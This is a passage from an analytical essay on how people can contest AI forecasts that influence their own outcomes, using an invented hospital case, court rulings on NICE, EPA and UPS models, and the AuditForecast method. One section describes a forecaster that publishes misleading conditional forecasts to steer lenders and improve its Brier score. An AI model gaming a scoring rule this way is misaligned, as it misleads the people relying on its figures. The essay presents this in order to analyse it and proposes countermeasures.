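Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also prove that a decision maker who uses extra evidence perfectly will, on average, make no more mistakes than before. In practice, though, a conventional credit model has a fixed list of inputs with no place for the student's drafts, so the challenger has to argue about how much they matter. An AI forecaster built on a language model can read a new document and forecast again, so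 there is less reason to leave such evidence out.

The proof assumes that the decision maker always gets the extra evidence, whichever way it points. But a hospital that challenges a forecast will submit the state's promise of a grant and leave out that a surgeon has just resigned. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their account works best when both sides want the right answer, and they leave open the questions raised by disputes between adversaries. When the forecast is about a public event, a reviewer can partly solve this problem by inviting evidence from others who know about the hospital, such as its nurses, its lenders and even a rival. The reviewer also has to check the date of each item, because a lender's departure caused by the forecast would otherwise count as new evidence for it.

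### Equally good models that disagree

The remaining ground that Freiesleben and colleagues give is predictive multiplicity, where models that perform about equally well overall give conflicting predictions about the same case. This happens because building a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start its training. If the decision maker has no good reason to prefer the model it used, it has no good reason to prefer that model's prediction over the others'.

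Disagreement between equally good versions of a forecaster gives a lower bound on the chance of error. Suppose 20 such versions of the invented forecaster read the same evidence, and 12 put the chance of closure at 50% or more while 8 put it lower. A version picked at random has a 40% chance of being wrong if the higher verdict is correct, and a 60% chance if the lower one is. So the chance of error is at least 40%, the share of the smaller group. The bound assumes that the inputs are correct, and estimates from a small number of versions tend to be too low.

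Disagreement between versions is a strong ground for a rejected borrower, since the bank could reasonably give her the benefit of the doubt. Who should get it is less clear when the forecast is about a hospital. A lower figure helps the hospital, but if it is wrong, it hurts a nurse who turns down another job because of it. Disagreement is therefore a better reason for publishing the whole spread than for replacing 60% with 40%. Agreement is a weak defence if all the versions share the same underlying language model and so the same blind spots.

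The lower bound assumes that there is one true probability for the models to get right or wrong, which may not hold for performative forecasts. In the invented case, one version could give 10% and another 95% without either being in error, even though they agree about every fact, including how the lenders will behave. Before treating disagreement as evidence of a mistake, a reviewer should compare all versions on a quantity that publishing doesn't change, such as the estimate before publication.

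### What an explanation can prove

Many researchers have hoped that automatic explanations of a model's output would give people grounds to contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three standard methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, which shows whether each input pushed the prediction up or down. Anchors looks for a set of conditions that is enough to produce the result in similar cases.

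Suppose LIME shows that, around the invented hospital, larger cash reserves raise the predicted chance of closure, which looks absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the hospital's intuition is right and LIME's formula fits the model closely, this establishes only that the model's estimate is off "somewhere" near the hospital's case. The estimate for the hospital itself could still be correct. Surprising counterfactuals and Anchors can show a bit more, that the model classifies some similar case wrongly, but that case needn't be the hospital's. Since most models err somewhere, this is weak evidence against the hospital's forecast.

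The intuition may also be wrong. A bank that lends to an 18-year-old and refuses an otherwise identical 17-year-old isn't being arbitrary, because the law treats them differently. A hospital with unusually large reserves may just have sold a building.

How damaging this is depends on what the challenger wants the explanation to do. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a "triggering" standard, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an "overturn" standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard and require only a serious possibility of error. An absurd explanation could sometimes meet that standard, especially if the case it gets wrong is almost identical to the hospital's. It also gives an external auditor an error to investigate, which may well affect another hospital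 even if it doesn't affect this one.

In other respects their account is narrower. They define contestability as providing information that the subject of a decision can use as grounds for demanding that it be revoked. They have in mind one layperson challenging a past decision, which they assume for simplicity that a machine made alone. They treat whether an organisation should be using the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. The invented hospital's case hardly fits this definition, because the forecast affects many parties, human lenders act on it, and it is still doing damage when the challenge begins. On a strict reading, the hospital could complain only against its lenders, and perhaps not even them, because people made the lending decisions.

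It makes some sense to keep the categories apart, since a nurse who wants one figure changed needs different information from a regulator deciding whether to trust the forecaster. But the categories are harder to separate for a public forecast, where the main dispute is often whether the forecaster should have published it at all.

Huang and Grote cover discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. If the test result lost him an interview, and the result reflected a condition that didn't affect his work, he has grounds for complaint however well the test predicts performance in general. Likewise, if a forecaster rates a hospital as riskier because of the racial make-up of its town, the patients can object even if the forecast is accurate. A counterfactual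 explanation is good evidence here, because the complaint is that the hospital would have got a different figure if the town's racial make-up had been different.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true at once, and a forecaster that chooses which to disclose may say only that the hospital needed more cash. Huang and Grote would therefore let challengers run a limited number of what-if queries on the model themselves, with help from a caseworker. For simple data errors, they recommend the easier step of showing people their records and asking if they are correct.

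### An unexplained choice between self-consistent forecasts

A forecaster with accurate, complete facts and an excellent model might publish 95% when 10% would also have come true if published. Accuracy doesn't settle which figure to publish, so affected parties can make two complaints that the grounds above don't cover: that the forecaster had no good reason for choosing 95%, or that it never disclosed that it had a choice.

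This ground applies only to performative forecasts, and it needs some standard for what counts as a good reason. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as a standard of honesty, because people can rely on a figure that remains true after they have read it. They add that a powerful AI forecaster ideally shouldn't consider how to influence the world at all or, failing that, should choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. These two ideals can conflict in the hospital case. If the lenders were already leaving, a forecaster that ignores its influence would publish 95%, while one that chooses the forecast with the better result would publish 10% and save the hospital.

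Reasonable people could defend either policy. But a forecaster can't reasonably justify publishing 95% by saying that 95% gets a better Brier score, or that the forecaster had no choice.

Publishing 95% is no more neutral than publishing the kinder figure, because both bring about an outcome. A forecaster therefore has a weak objection if it says that choosing the kinder figure would make it an advocate for the hospital. A better objection is that it may not have known the lenders would react this way. In that case it didn't choose between two forecasts, and a challenger can only complain that it should have found out. That complaint is fair to a forecaster that sells its figures to lenders, but much less fair to one whose blog post a lender happened to read.

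Disclosing that 10% and 95% are both self-consistent forecasts could also cause problems. The lenders in the invented example react to a single figure, and the example doesn't specify how they would react to being told about both. Some might understand that the hospital is safe as long as they all stay, while others might notice only the 95%. A forecaster that wants to be open about its choice therefore needs a clearer way to state what it knows.

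### Conditional forecasts as a target for accuracy

The forecaster could publish a conditional forecast, such as a 10% chance of closure if the lenders renew and a 95% chance if they withdraw. This removes the choice between self-consistent forecasts, because the forecaster no longer has to predict whether the lenders will renew.

Conditional forecasts are even more useful when no self-consistent forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid example. If forecasters put the chance of many infections above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. If they put it at 50% or less, the government does nothing and there are many. Every possible figure is wrong, so a complaint of inaccuracy would always succeed, however good the forecaster was. But the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the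 government does. Boeken and colleagues also mention that researchers in Germany and Poland avoided the problem by forecasting only over periods too short for new restrictions to make much difference, but that wouldn't help with a forecast of a hospital's next two years.

The conditional forecast works because of a property that Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. Once one knows how people responded, the forecast itself makes no further difference to the outcome:

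$$P(Y \mid A, \mathrm{do}(F)) = P(Y \mid A)$$

Here Y is the outcome, A is the response, and do(F) means publishing the forecast F. If the equation holds, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast. The hospital can then argue that 10% is too high for the case where lenders renew, and what happened to similar hospitals whose lenders renewed is evidence for or against that claim.

But only one of the responses will happen. If the lenders renew, nobody will learn whether 95% was right for the case in which they withdraw. A forecaster can exploit this. Boeken and colleagues describe one that finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. It forecasts a terrible jam there, the drivers all take Route B, and no one discovers that Route A would have been clear. The hospital's forecaster could do the same by publishing 96% if the lenders renew and 95% if they withdraw. The lenders would see no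 point in renewing, and the forecaster would get an expected Brier score of 0.0475, better than the 0.09 it would have gotten by forecasting honestly.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, including the Brier score, rewards correct conditional forecasts in every such situation. One of their solutions is to score only the forecaster's error, (p − f)², and ignore the remaining uncertainty. An honest forecaster would then do equally well whether the lenders renewed or withdrew. But the scorer has to estimate p from comparable cases. A single hospital supplies only one case, and the estimate requires at least two for each response that occurs, and in practice many more to be reliable.

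Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete by giving each one its own score minus the average score of its rivals. The uncertainty that comes with a given response is the same for all of them, so it cancels out, and no forecaster gains by steering lenders towards the more predictable result. Hudson's main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that a single decision maker picks the response. The second assumption doesn't hold for the invented hospital, whose six lenders would each like to leave before the others do.

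Forecast-invariance may also fail, and Boeken and colleagues admit that it can be hard to justify in practice. If nurses read "95% if lenders withdraw" and start to resign, the hospital may close even though the lenders stay, and the forecast will have made its own 10% figure wrong. Past cases can also mislead. Lenders tend to renew when they know something good about a hospital, so the hospitals whose lenders renewed were probably safer to begin with, which makes renewal look more protective than it is.

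The forecaster could also condition on how the nurses respond, and then on how the patients and the state respond. Each added condition makes forecast-invariance more plausible but at least doubles the number of forecasts. If the lenders, nurses, patients and state each have two options, there are 16 forecasts, and only one of them can be checked against what happens to the hospital.

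## What courts demand when an official forecast is challenged

Courts often have to review conditional forecasts that nobody can check afterwards, because the decisions based on them stop the conditions from occurring. If a competition authority bans a merger because it expects prices to rise, nobody learns whether they would have risen. If a health service refuses to buy a drug because it expects too little benefit for the money, few patients take the drug, so the forecast is hard to check.

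Judges also know less about econometrics or bone disease than the officials whose work they review, so they usually ask whether the people affected by a forecast could test the model behind it, whether the officials explained the forecast when they made it, and whether the evidence could support it. They rarely ask whether the forecast is right. The invented hospital would want to ask its forecaster the same questions. But the cases concern public bodies and rest on laws that mostly don't bind private companies, so each demand needs a separate justification before it can apply to an AI forecaster.

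### A model the challenger can run

NICE advises the National Health Service in England and Wales on which treatments are worth their cost. Clinical trials are too short to show this, so NICE relies on computer models that project the trial results over a longer period and a wider group of patients. Their main result is the cost of each extra year of life, adjusted for the patient's quality of life. According to the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), NICE generally accepted a cost of about £20,000 and did not normally recommend treatments above about £30,000.

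NICE gave only limited approval to Eisai's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model, so the company could see the calculations but couldn't change the inputs. Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* explains that Eisai wanted a "fully executable" copy so it could test the model's reliability by running it with different inputs and assumptions. The invented hospital could use a read-only copy to see everything that went into the 60% forecast, but it would need an executable copy to enter the loan that its bank has already renewed and see whether the figure fell below 50%.

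In *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to release the executable version of its model, because the model was central to its decision and companies without a working copy were at a significant disadvantage in challenging it. NICE pointed out that it already disclosed a great deal, but the judges thought this also counted against it, because it showed how important the exercise was and made the refusal to release the working model stand out as the one exception. NICE also objected that release might add two or three months to each appraisal. Lord Justice Richards replied that appraisals were already lengthy and that courts should be very slow to let administrative inconvenience outweigh fairness.

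The ruling gave Eisai a chance to look for mistakes in the model but did not establish that there were any. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that NICE had to send the model to every organisation it was consulting, which then had 42 days to examine it and respond. After it was refused permission to appeal further, NICE accepted that it must release executable models to such organisations on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

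A challenger also needs to see the version of the model used in the decision. In January 2013 the European Commission banned the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT Express. It relied mainly on an econometric model, which indicated that prices were likely to rise in most of the markets concerned. The Commission had shown UPS one version of the model, then altered it considerably and used the new version without letting UPS comment on the changes. A lower EU court annulled the ban, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that ruling in *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019). The Court accepted that the Commission has to decide mergers quickly but held that it still had to disclose the final model.

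An AI forecaster could easily repeat the Commission's mistake accidentally. If it updates its system every month, a hospital that complains in May may get to test the May version, even though the forecast that frightened its lenders came from the March version.

### Models built on confidential data

Disclosure is harder when someone else owns part of the model. The drug company Servier challenged NICE's guidance on osteoporosis. Researchers at Sheffield University had built the model behind the guidance, using unpublished equations that predicted a woman's risk of a fracture from her age, bone density and other factors. John Kanis, an outside professor, owned the equations and had supplied them on condition that they stayed confidential. NICE released no copy of the model, not even a read-only one, because a reader could have worked out the equations from it. The committee that relied on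 the model had not seen it either.

In Servier's case against NICE, the High Court held that NICE must normally disclose the working model and its data, and should not normally promise to keep them secret. NICE may make an exception if the material is important enough and it has tried hard to get permission to disclose it. If it does make such a promise, it must still take all reasonable steps to get released from it. The court rejected both Servier's argument that NICE always had to disclose its models after the *Eisai* ruling and NICE's argument that its promise of confidentiality came first. The judge thought that NICE could not simply break its word, since nobody would then trust it with confidential data again.

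NICE had not tried hard enough to get Kanis's agreement to share his equations. In February 2008 Kanis wrote that he was willing in principle to make them available, and offered to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms. In an internal email, an official suggested repeating the request so that NICE would formally have done "our duty", and then taking no further action. The chief executive sent letters but never arranged a meeting. The judge said NICE should have explored showing the data to named people at each organisation who promised to keep it confidential. Kanis told the court he was open to this.

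The same compromise could work for the hospital. Suppose one lender told the invented forecaster in confidence that it was thinking of leaving. The forecaster might not be able to tell the hospital or the town, but an accountant acting for the hospital could examine the information under a promise of secrecy, as could an adviser appointed by the nurses' union. The drawback is that the accountant might know the forecast is based on a rumour and be unable to tell the hospital's managers which lender to call.

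### Reasons given at the time

A challenger can use a working model to see how a forecast responds to its inputs, but not why the forecaster chose that model or trusted those inputs. The challenger also needs the forecaster's reasons, and courts prefer reasons given at the time of the decision.

An American court must judge an agency's action solely on the grounds the agency gave, and if those grounds are inadequate, the court can't supply better ones. Otherwise an agency could decide first and leave its lawyers to find a justification once somebody sued. The rule comes from a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company, whose managers had bought shares while the reorganisation was under way. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme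 Court sent the matter back because the Commission's stated reasons didn't support its order. The Commission then reached the same result for different reasons, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order and restated the rule.

English judges similarly distinguish between explaining a decision and rationalising it afterwards, but the difference can be hard to identify. In Servier's trial of 4,932 women, its osteoporosis drug reduced hip fractures by 15% overall, which wasn't statistically significant. The European medicines regulator then suggested looking only at women over 74 with low bone density, and Servier found a 36% reduction in that group. The regulator accepted this figure, but NICE's committee used the 15% and wrote that it "did not accept" the 36%.

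The NICE committee didn't write down the reasons for its decision. When Servier sued, a NICE official explained that choosing a subgroup after seeing the results makes bias more likely, and that there was no biological reason for the drug to work better in older women. These are good reasons, and the High Court believed that the committee had held them all along. In the Court of Appeal's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), Lady Justice Smith accepted that the committee's document gave no reason. A published summary under the same title records that Servier won and that NICE had to decide again.

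Even so, Servier admitted that a rival drug was much cheaper and would remain the first choice, so it could hope at best for a somewhat more favourable recommendation.

### One forecast, reviewed twice

An American dispute over air pollution gives a better idea of what challengers gain when a court insists on reasons. Power stations emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and the wind carries both into other states. In the late 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to cap these emissions across much of the eastern United States. It had to forecast how much fuel each state's power stations would burn in the summer of 2007, measured by the heat that the fuel would produce. The EPA's *Response to Court Remand on NOX SIP Call and Section 126 Rule* (2002) gives the method, which amounts to

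$$B = H \times g \times 0.15$$

Here B is the state's emissions budget for large power stations, in pounds. H is the heat from the fuel they burned in the summer of 1995 or 1996, whichever was higher, in millions of British thermal units. The growth factor g scales H to the EPA's forecast for 2007, and 0.15 is the pounds of nitrogen oxides the EPA allowed per million units of heat. A forecast that was too low would therefore make the cap too tight. If a state's power stations burned 10% more fuel than the EPA had predicted, they would have to cut their emissions per unit of heat by a further 9% or buy permits.

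The EPA took g from a computer model of the electricity industry. It ran the model for 2001–2010 and applied the average growth rate from those years to 1996–2007. Power companies objected that this understated growth in some states. In Michigan and West Virginia, power stations had already burned more fuel in 1998 than the EPA predicted for 2007, so the forecast implied that fuel use would fall over the next nine years.

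In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the EPA's general use of the model. Several states had offered higher forecasts, and the judges said these might be correct but the states hadn't proved it. The court did not accept the growth rates, however, because the EPA had never explained why it chose them when the evidence suggested they were wrong.

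The EPA argued in court that power stations could always buy extra permits, but the judges answered that the stations would have to pay for them. It said that fuel use varies from year to year, but this didn't explain why its forecast for 2007 was well below the 1998 level. It also said that errors for individual states would largely cancel out across the region, but the budgets applied state by state. The EPA had also used one set of growth rates for the budgets and another to estimate the cost of meeting them, without clearly explaining why. Citing *Chenery*, the court remanded the growth rates to the EPA for an explanation.

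Nearly a year later, in May 2002, the EPA announced that it would keep the same rates, and this time it had reasons. The model covered most of the period that mattered, and no other available forecast treated all the states consistently. Adding more years to the model would have meant simplifying something else. Newer data showed that fuel use in Michigan and West Virginia had fallen since 1998, and by 2001 Michigan's was 8.7% below the level forecast for 2007. Older records showed that a state's fuel use could decline for several years at a time.

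West Virginia, Illinois and several companies and industry groups sued again and lost. In *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had adequately explained its choice and that the evidence against the forecast had greatly weakened. The court refused to consider two other complaints, about how the EPA had estimated electricity demand and how it had divided regional forecasts among states, because nobody had raised them in the original proceedings.

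After three years, the growth rates were unchanged, but the challengers had a published explanation and a check against real data. Their deadline had also moved from May 2003 to May 2004, but an order in a related case had already postponed the states' deadline, so the growth-rate dispute explains at most part of the extension.

This was a poor result for the challengers, but the remand was still a test the forecast could have failed. If Michigan's fuel use had kept rising, the EPA would have found it very hard to defend the old figure. A more serious worry is that the EPA had already committed to an answer before it looked for reasons. *Chenery* stops lawyers from inventing a justification in court, but an agency can still invent one on remand. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking what would have changed the agency's mind.

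### How strictly to test a prediction

Whether the reasons for a forecast are good enough depends on how strictly the court tests them, which is called the standard of review. American courts usually defer to agencies on predictions and accept any reasonable one, even if they would have preferred another. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for the purpose of licensing reactors, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, saying that courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

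The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, but courts still defer to agencies' predictions, perhaps more than before. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had found that the environmental review did not adequately address the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed and told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much such a review should cover.

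European courts describe their task differently. The European Commission had banned Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, from buying a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles, because it predicted that Tetra would use its power over cartons to gain control of the bottle-machine market. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters. But it held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Such a forecast needs particular care because the Commission has to work out which of several possible chains of cause and effect is most likely. The Commission also had to consider Tetra's promises about its future behaviour.

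The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. The D.C. Circuit spoke of "great deference" in 2001 but rejected the EPA's growth rates because a model must have a rational relationship to the real world. If the invented forecaster published 60% where other careful forecasters might have said 50% or 70%, neither an American nor a European judge would interfere. Both probably would if the forecaster had ignored the renewed loan after the hospital pointed it out.

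The difference matters most when evidence is missing and nobody has complained about it in time. A European judge who asks whether the evidence is complete has more reason to look for gaps. American courts expect challengers to raise gaps early and may refuse to consider them later, as happened to West Virginia and Illinois. That rule is reasonable where an agency has published its plans and invited comments, but it would be unfair to a nurse who first hears of a closure forecast when a lender acts on it.

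### How much a procedural mistake matters

Courts also disagree about what should happen when an official breaks procedural rules. In the merger case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that UPS only had to show it had lost a chance to defend itself better, "even if that chance is slight", not that seeing the final model would have changed the Commission's decision. A higher threshold would have given the Commission less reason to be open about its models and made its decisions harder for courts to review.

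The American states faced a much higher threshold. The EPA had released its new data in two batches and invited comments only on the first. The D.C. Circuit agreed that this was a mistake, but under the Clean Air Act it could overturn the rule only if there was a "substantial likelihood" that the rule would have changed significantly without the mistake. Illinois said it would have submitted evidence about its nuclear power stations, but it had already done so in response to the first batch, so the mistake made no difference.

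But the second batch was important. According to the EPA, it included the figures for 2001 and records of fuel use going back to 1960. The court relied on this kind of evidence when it found that Michigan's fuel use had fallen back and that long declines had happened before. Under the European test, the states could have argued that they had lost at least a slight chance to dispute the figures on which they lost the case, and they might well have won.

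The comparison isn't entirely fair, because UPS was defending itself against a ban on one merger, while the states were commenting on a general rule, and general rules would be hard to put into effect if every error could undo them. But the higher threshold is especially hard to meet when a model is undisclosed. To show that access would probably have changed the result, a challenger needs to know what is wrong with the model, which it can't find out without access.

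A low threshold for annulment doesn't guarantee a useful remedy. UPS abandoned its purchase of TNT as soon as the Commission announced the ban, and FedEx had bought TNT by the time the courts annulled the ban. UPS then sued for €1.74 billion. Ashurst's *UPS loses €1.74 billion damages claim against European Commission* explains that the lower court accepted that withholding the final model was a "sufficiently serious breach" of UPS's rights but refused damages. UPS lost again on appeal. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Termination of the UPS-TNT merger agreement* (2023), the Court reasoned that UPS itself had broken the causal link between the breach and its losses by giving up the deal immediately.

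This reasoning would favor forecasters. In the invented hospital example, the forecaster could say that the lenders chose to withdraw, and that the hospital chose to close when it might have looked for other lenders. Each choice would arguably break the link between the forecast and the harm, even if the forecaster knew that both choices were almost certain to follow. A hospital that wants to survive therefore can't count on compensation later, and needs the mistake corrected while its lenders can still change their minds.

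### Which demands suit a private forecaster

No statute requires an AI start-up to do what NICE or the EPA had to do, so its duties would have to come from its customers, a banking regulator or its own promise. Whoever drafts those duties should not copy all of the courts' rules, because public bodies have duties and advantages that a private forecaster lacks.

Executable access, which lets challengers run the model, would also work well for forecasts made by language models. NICE's complaint about delay is weak here because these forecasts are quick and cheap to produce. Challengers can also test the model on the forecaster's own computers, so the forecaster needn't give them a copy. But language models can give different answers to the same question. If the hospital adds the renewed loan and the forecast drops from 60% to 52%, the drop may be due to chance. The forecaster should run the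 model many times with and without the loan and report the average difference.

Unlimited access would be risky too. A hospital that could run the model thousands of times might learn which phrases in its annual report lower the forecast and write its next report accordingly. A cap on the number of runs, like the one Huang and Grote suggest for what-if queries, would help, especially if the reviewer could see every run, so that the hospital couldn't try 40 variations and submit only the two it liked.

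The rule on contemporaneous reasons matters even more for AI than for officials, because a language model can produce a fluent defence of 60%, or of 30%, within seconds and as often as anyone asks, whereas a NICE committee needs time and a witness willing to sign a statement to justify itself afterwards. A reviewer should therefore give weight only to reasons that the forecaster stored when it made the forecast, although even those may not be the ones that produced the figure. The forecaster may explain its stored reasons later, as NICE tried to do, but it shouldn't add new ones and claim they were there all along.

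For procedural mistakes, the sensible threshold depends on what the hospital wants. Rerunning a forecast takes little effort, so the slight chance that satisfied the European court should be enough to get a rerun. For withdrawal, something closer to the American threshold seems right, provided that the hospital has first had access to the model. Nurses and patients may need the forecast's warning. If a hospital could get a sound forecast withdrawn because someone sent it the wrong version of a model, it could suppress that warning, much as legal threats stopped Edmit's list of colleges.

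### Deference to a forecast that helps cause its outcome

Deference is harder to justify for a private forecaster than the courts' other habits. Courts defer to agencies partly because agencies know more than judges do, and partly because a legislature gave them the job and elected politicians can take it away. No legislature gave an AI forecaster the job of predicting which hospitals will close, so the only reason to defer to it is expertise, and that expertise has to be demonstrated.

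A forecaster with a good record on ordinary forecasting questions would earn some deference on its estimate before publication, so a reviewer should hesitate to replace its reading of a hospital's accounts with another. It would earn much less deference on how lenders will react to the forecast, since they know their own intentions better than the forecaster does. The approach in *Tetra Laval* fits this part better, because the reviewer would have to examine how publication would affect the lenders and how their reaction would lead to closure. A lender's promise to renew would count as evidence, as Tetra's promises did.

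The usual argument for deference fails when several forecasts are self-consistent. If one careful forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain and another says 70%, a reviewer can accept either without doing harm. But in the invented case, forecasts of 10% and 95% would each come true if published. A reviewer who accepts any reasonable forecast would have to accept either one, and so would let the forecaster decide whether the town keeps its hospital. Courts do let agencies make choices that large, but as policy choices that the law has entrusted to them.

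A reviewer could require the hospital's forecaster to explain or change its figure without setting a new one, as the D.C. Circuit did with the EPA's forecast for Michigan. A reviewer who replaced 95% with 10% would be choosing the outcome just as the forecaster had, but with less expertise, and might be badly wrong about the lenders. That is a good reason for the reviewer not to set the figure, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever the forecaster chose.

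The reviewer would have to be more careful than the court was about data that arrived after the forecast, though. In 2004 the judges were reassured by newer data, which had moved towards the EPA's forecast. This was fairly safe, because the data ended in 2001 and the caps didn't take effect until 2004, so the forecast had probably had little influence on how much fuel power stations burned. Data from 2007 would have been much weaker evidence, because a low forecast meant a tight cap, which made it expensive to burn fuel, and lower fuel use would then have made the forecast look right.

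The hospital's forecaster could benefit from this effect within weeks. Suppose it published 60% without good reasons, and a reviewer sent the forecast back. By the time the forecaster answered, the lenders would have withdrawn and the hospital would be running out of cash. The forecaster could then keep or raise its figure and cite the newest accounts as confirmation. A reviewer should therefore accept new evidence only if publication couldn't have produced it, such as a state budget passed on schedule or a roof that was already leaking. An empty bank account would count only if the forecaster could show that the money would have run out without the forecast.

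## Getting usable reasons from an AI forecaster

A reviewer who sends a forecast back for an explanation needs to know what counts as one. A challenger can use a reason if it identifies a step they can dispute and shows how much the forecast would change if they succeeded. The invented hospital gains little from learning that the forecaster "considered its debts" unless it can also work out whether the figure would be below 50% without them.

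Most AI forecasters don't give reasons of this kind. They search the web, write a discussion and end with a probability. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) asked several systems whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. It had closed at $297.84 the day before. One of OpenAI's research agents made 24 web searches and listed five points for and three against. It put the chance of the necessary 0.7% rise at 30–40%, then suggested that the baseline might be nearer 50%, mentioned momentum and bad headlines, and settled on 45%.

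That report probably contains a mistake. It uses a standard deviation of about 1% for daily price changes, which under a normal distribution gives a 0.7% rise a chance of about 24%. But a challenger who spotted the mistake couldn't say what the forecast should have been, because the report never explains how 30–40% became 45%. The forecaster could admit the error and keep the 45%. Another OpenAI agent answered 75% to the same question, in prose that sounds just as reasonable, and the price closed below $300.

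### Building a forecast from odds

Cao and colleagues designed AuditForecast to make these steps explicit. It is a set of instructions and a required report format for an existing model. The model works in three stages.

1. It derives a base probability. It chooses a suitable quantitative method first and only then searches for the data that the method needs. For Apple it used a standard model of share prices, an overnight price of $296.71 and a daily volatility of 1.53%, which gave 23.6%. If no quantitative method fits, it makes a qualitative estimate. Either way, it has to state its method, data and assumptions.
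2. It looks for factors that the base probability leaves out. Each factor has to pass a scope check, which asks whether the base already accounts for it, and an independence check, which asks whether it shares a cause with another factor. The model revises, merges or discards factors that share a cause.
3. It gives each factor a multiplier and combines them by a fixed calculation.

The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If $o_0$ is the base odds, the final odds $o$ and probability $p$ are

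$$o = o_0 \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Each LR is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR_i = \frac{P(E_i \mid \text{event})}{P(E_i \mid \text{no event})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence $E_i$ if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed, which is why the independence check matters. Multiplying odds also keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%, whereas adding 30 percentage points to 80% would give 110%.

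AuditForecast used three factors in its Apple forecast: weak overnight trading in stock-index futures (0.85), the share's repeated failure to stay above $300 until the close (0.78), and strong recent results with a share buyback (1.12). Multiplying the initial odds of 0.308 by these factors gives 0.229, a probability of 19%. Someone who thinks the second factor is superstition can delete it, which raises the forecast to 23%.

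Cao and colleagues tested the method on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, using 831 questions for two of the models and 709 for the third. They compared its forecasts with those of ordinary agents, which used the same models but searched and reasoned freely, and with the probabilities implied by betting prices on Polymarket and Kalshi. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, where lower is better.

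| Model | Questions from | Ordinary agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini-3-flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini-3-flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

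AuditForecast beat the ordinary agent every time. It also beat market prices on Polymarket with all three models, but it beat Kalshi prices only with GPT-5.4. So a forecaster would struggle to argue that giving usable reasons must make its forecasts worse.

The results are less informative about hospitals, because every question resolved within a week and many concerned share prices, for which standard models exist. It is also unclear which parts of the method help. The Brier score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082 without the independence check, and by about as much when the model combined its factors in prose, but that comparison covered only 37 questions.

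### The hospital's forecast, factor by factor

Suppose the invented forecaster had used this method. It finds that 20% of comparable hospitals close within two years, so the base odds are 0.25. It then gives a multiplier of 3 to news of the hospital's growing debt and a multiplier of 2 to staff departures:

$$0.25 \times 3 \times 2 = 1.5, \qquad \frac{1.5}{1 + 1.5} = 60\%$$

The hospital replies that its staff left because of the debt, so the departures add no evidence beyond the debt itself. If that is right, the second factor fails the independence check, the odds fall to 0.75 and the forecast falls to 43%. The lenders withdraw at 50%, so the correction saves the hospital, even though 43% isn't self-consistent either.

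The hospital can also work out in advance which arguments are worth making. To get the forecast below 50%, it has to bring the odds below 1. It could do this by cutting the debt multiplier from 3 to below 2, the departures multiplier from 2 to below 1.33, or the base probability from 20% to below about 14%. Even if the hospital is right that the debt multiplier should be only 2.5, the forecast would still be 56%. The hospital could also use the scope check. If the 20% came from hospitals that were already heavily indebted, the debt shouldn't count again, and the forecast would be 33%.

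Double counting will rarely be complete, since some nurses would have left anyway. The right multiplier for departures depends on how much more common they are at hospitals that close than at hospitals *with similar debts* that survive. A multiplier of 1.2 would give a forecast of 47%, and 1.5 would give 53%.

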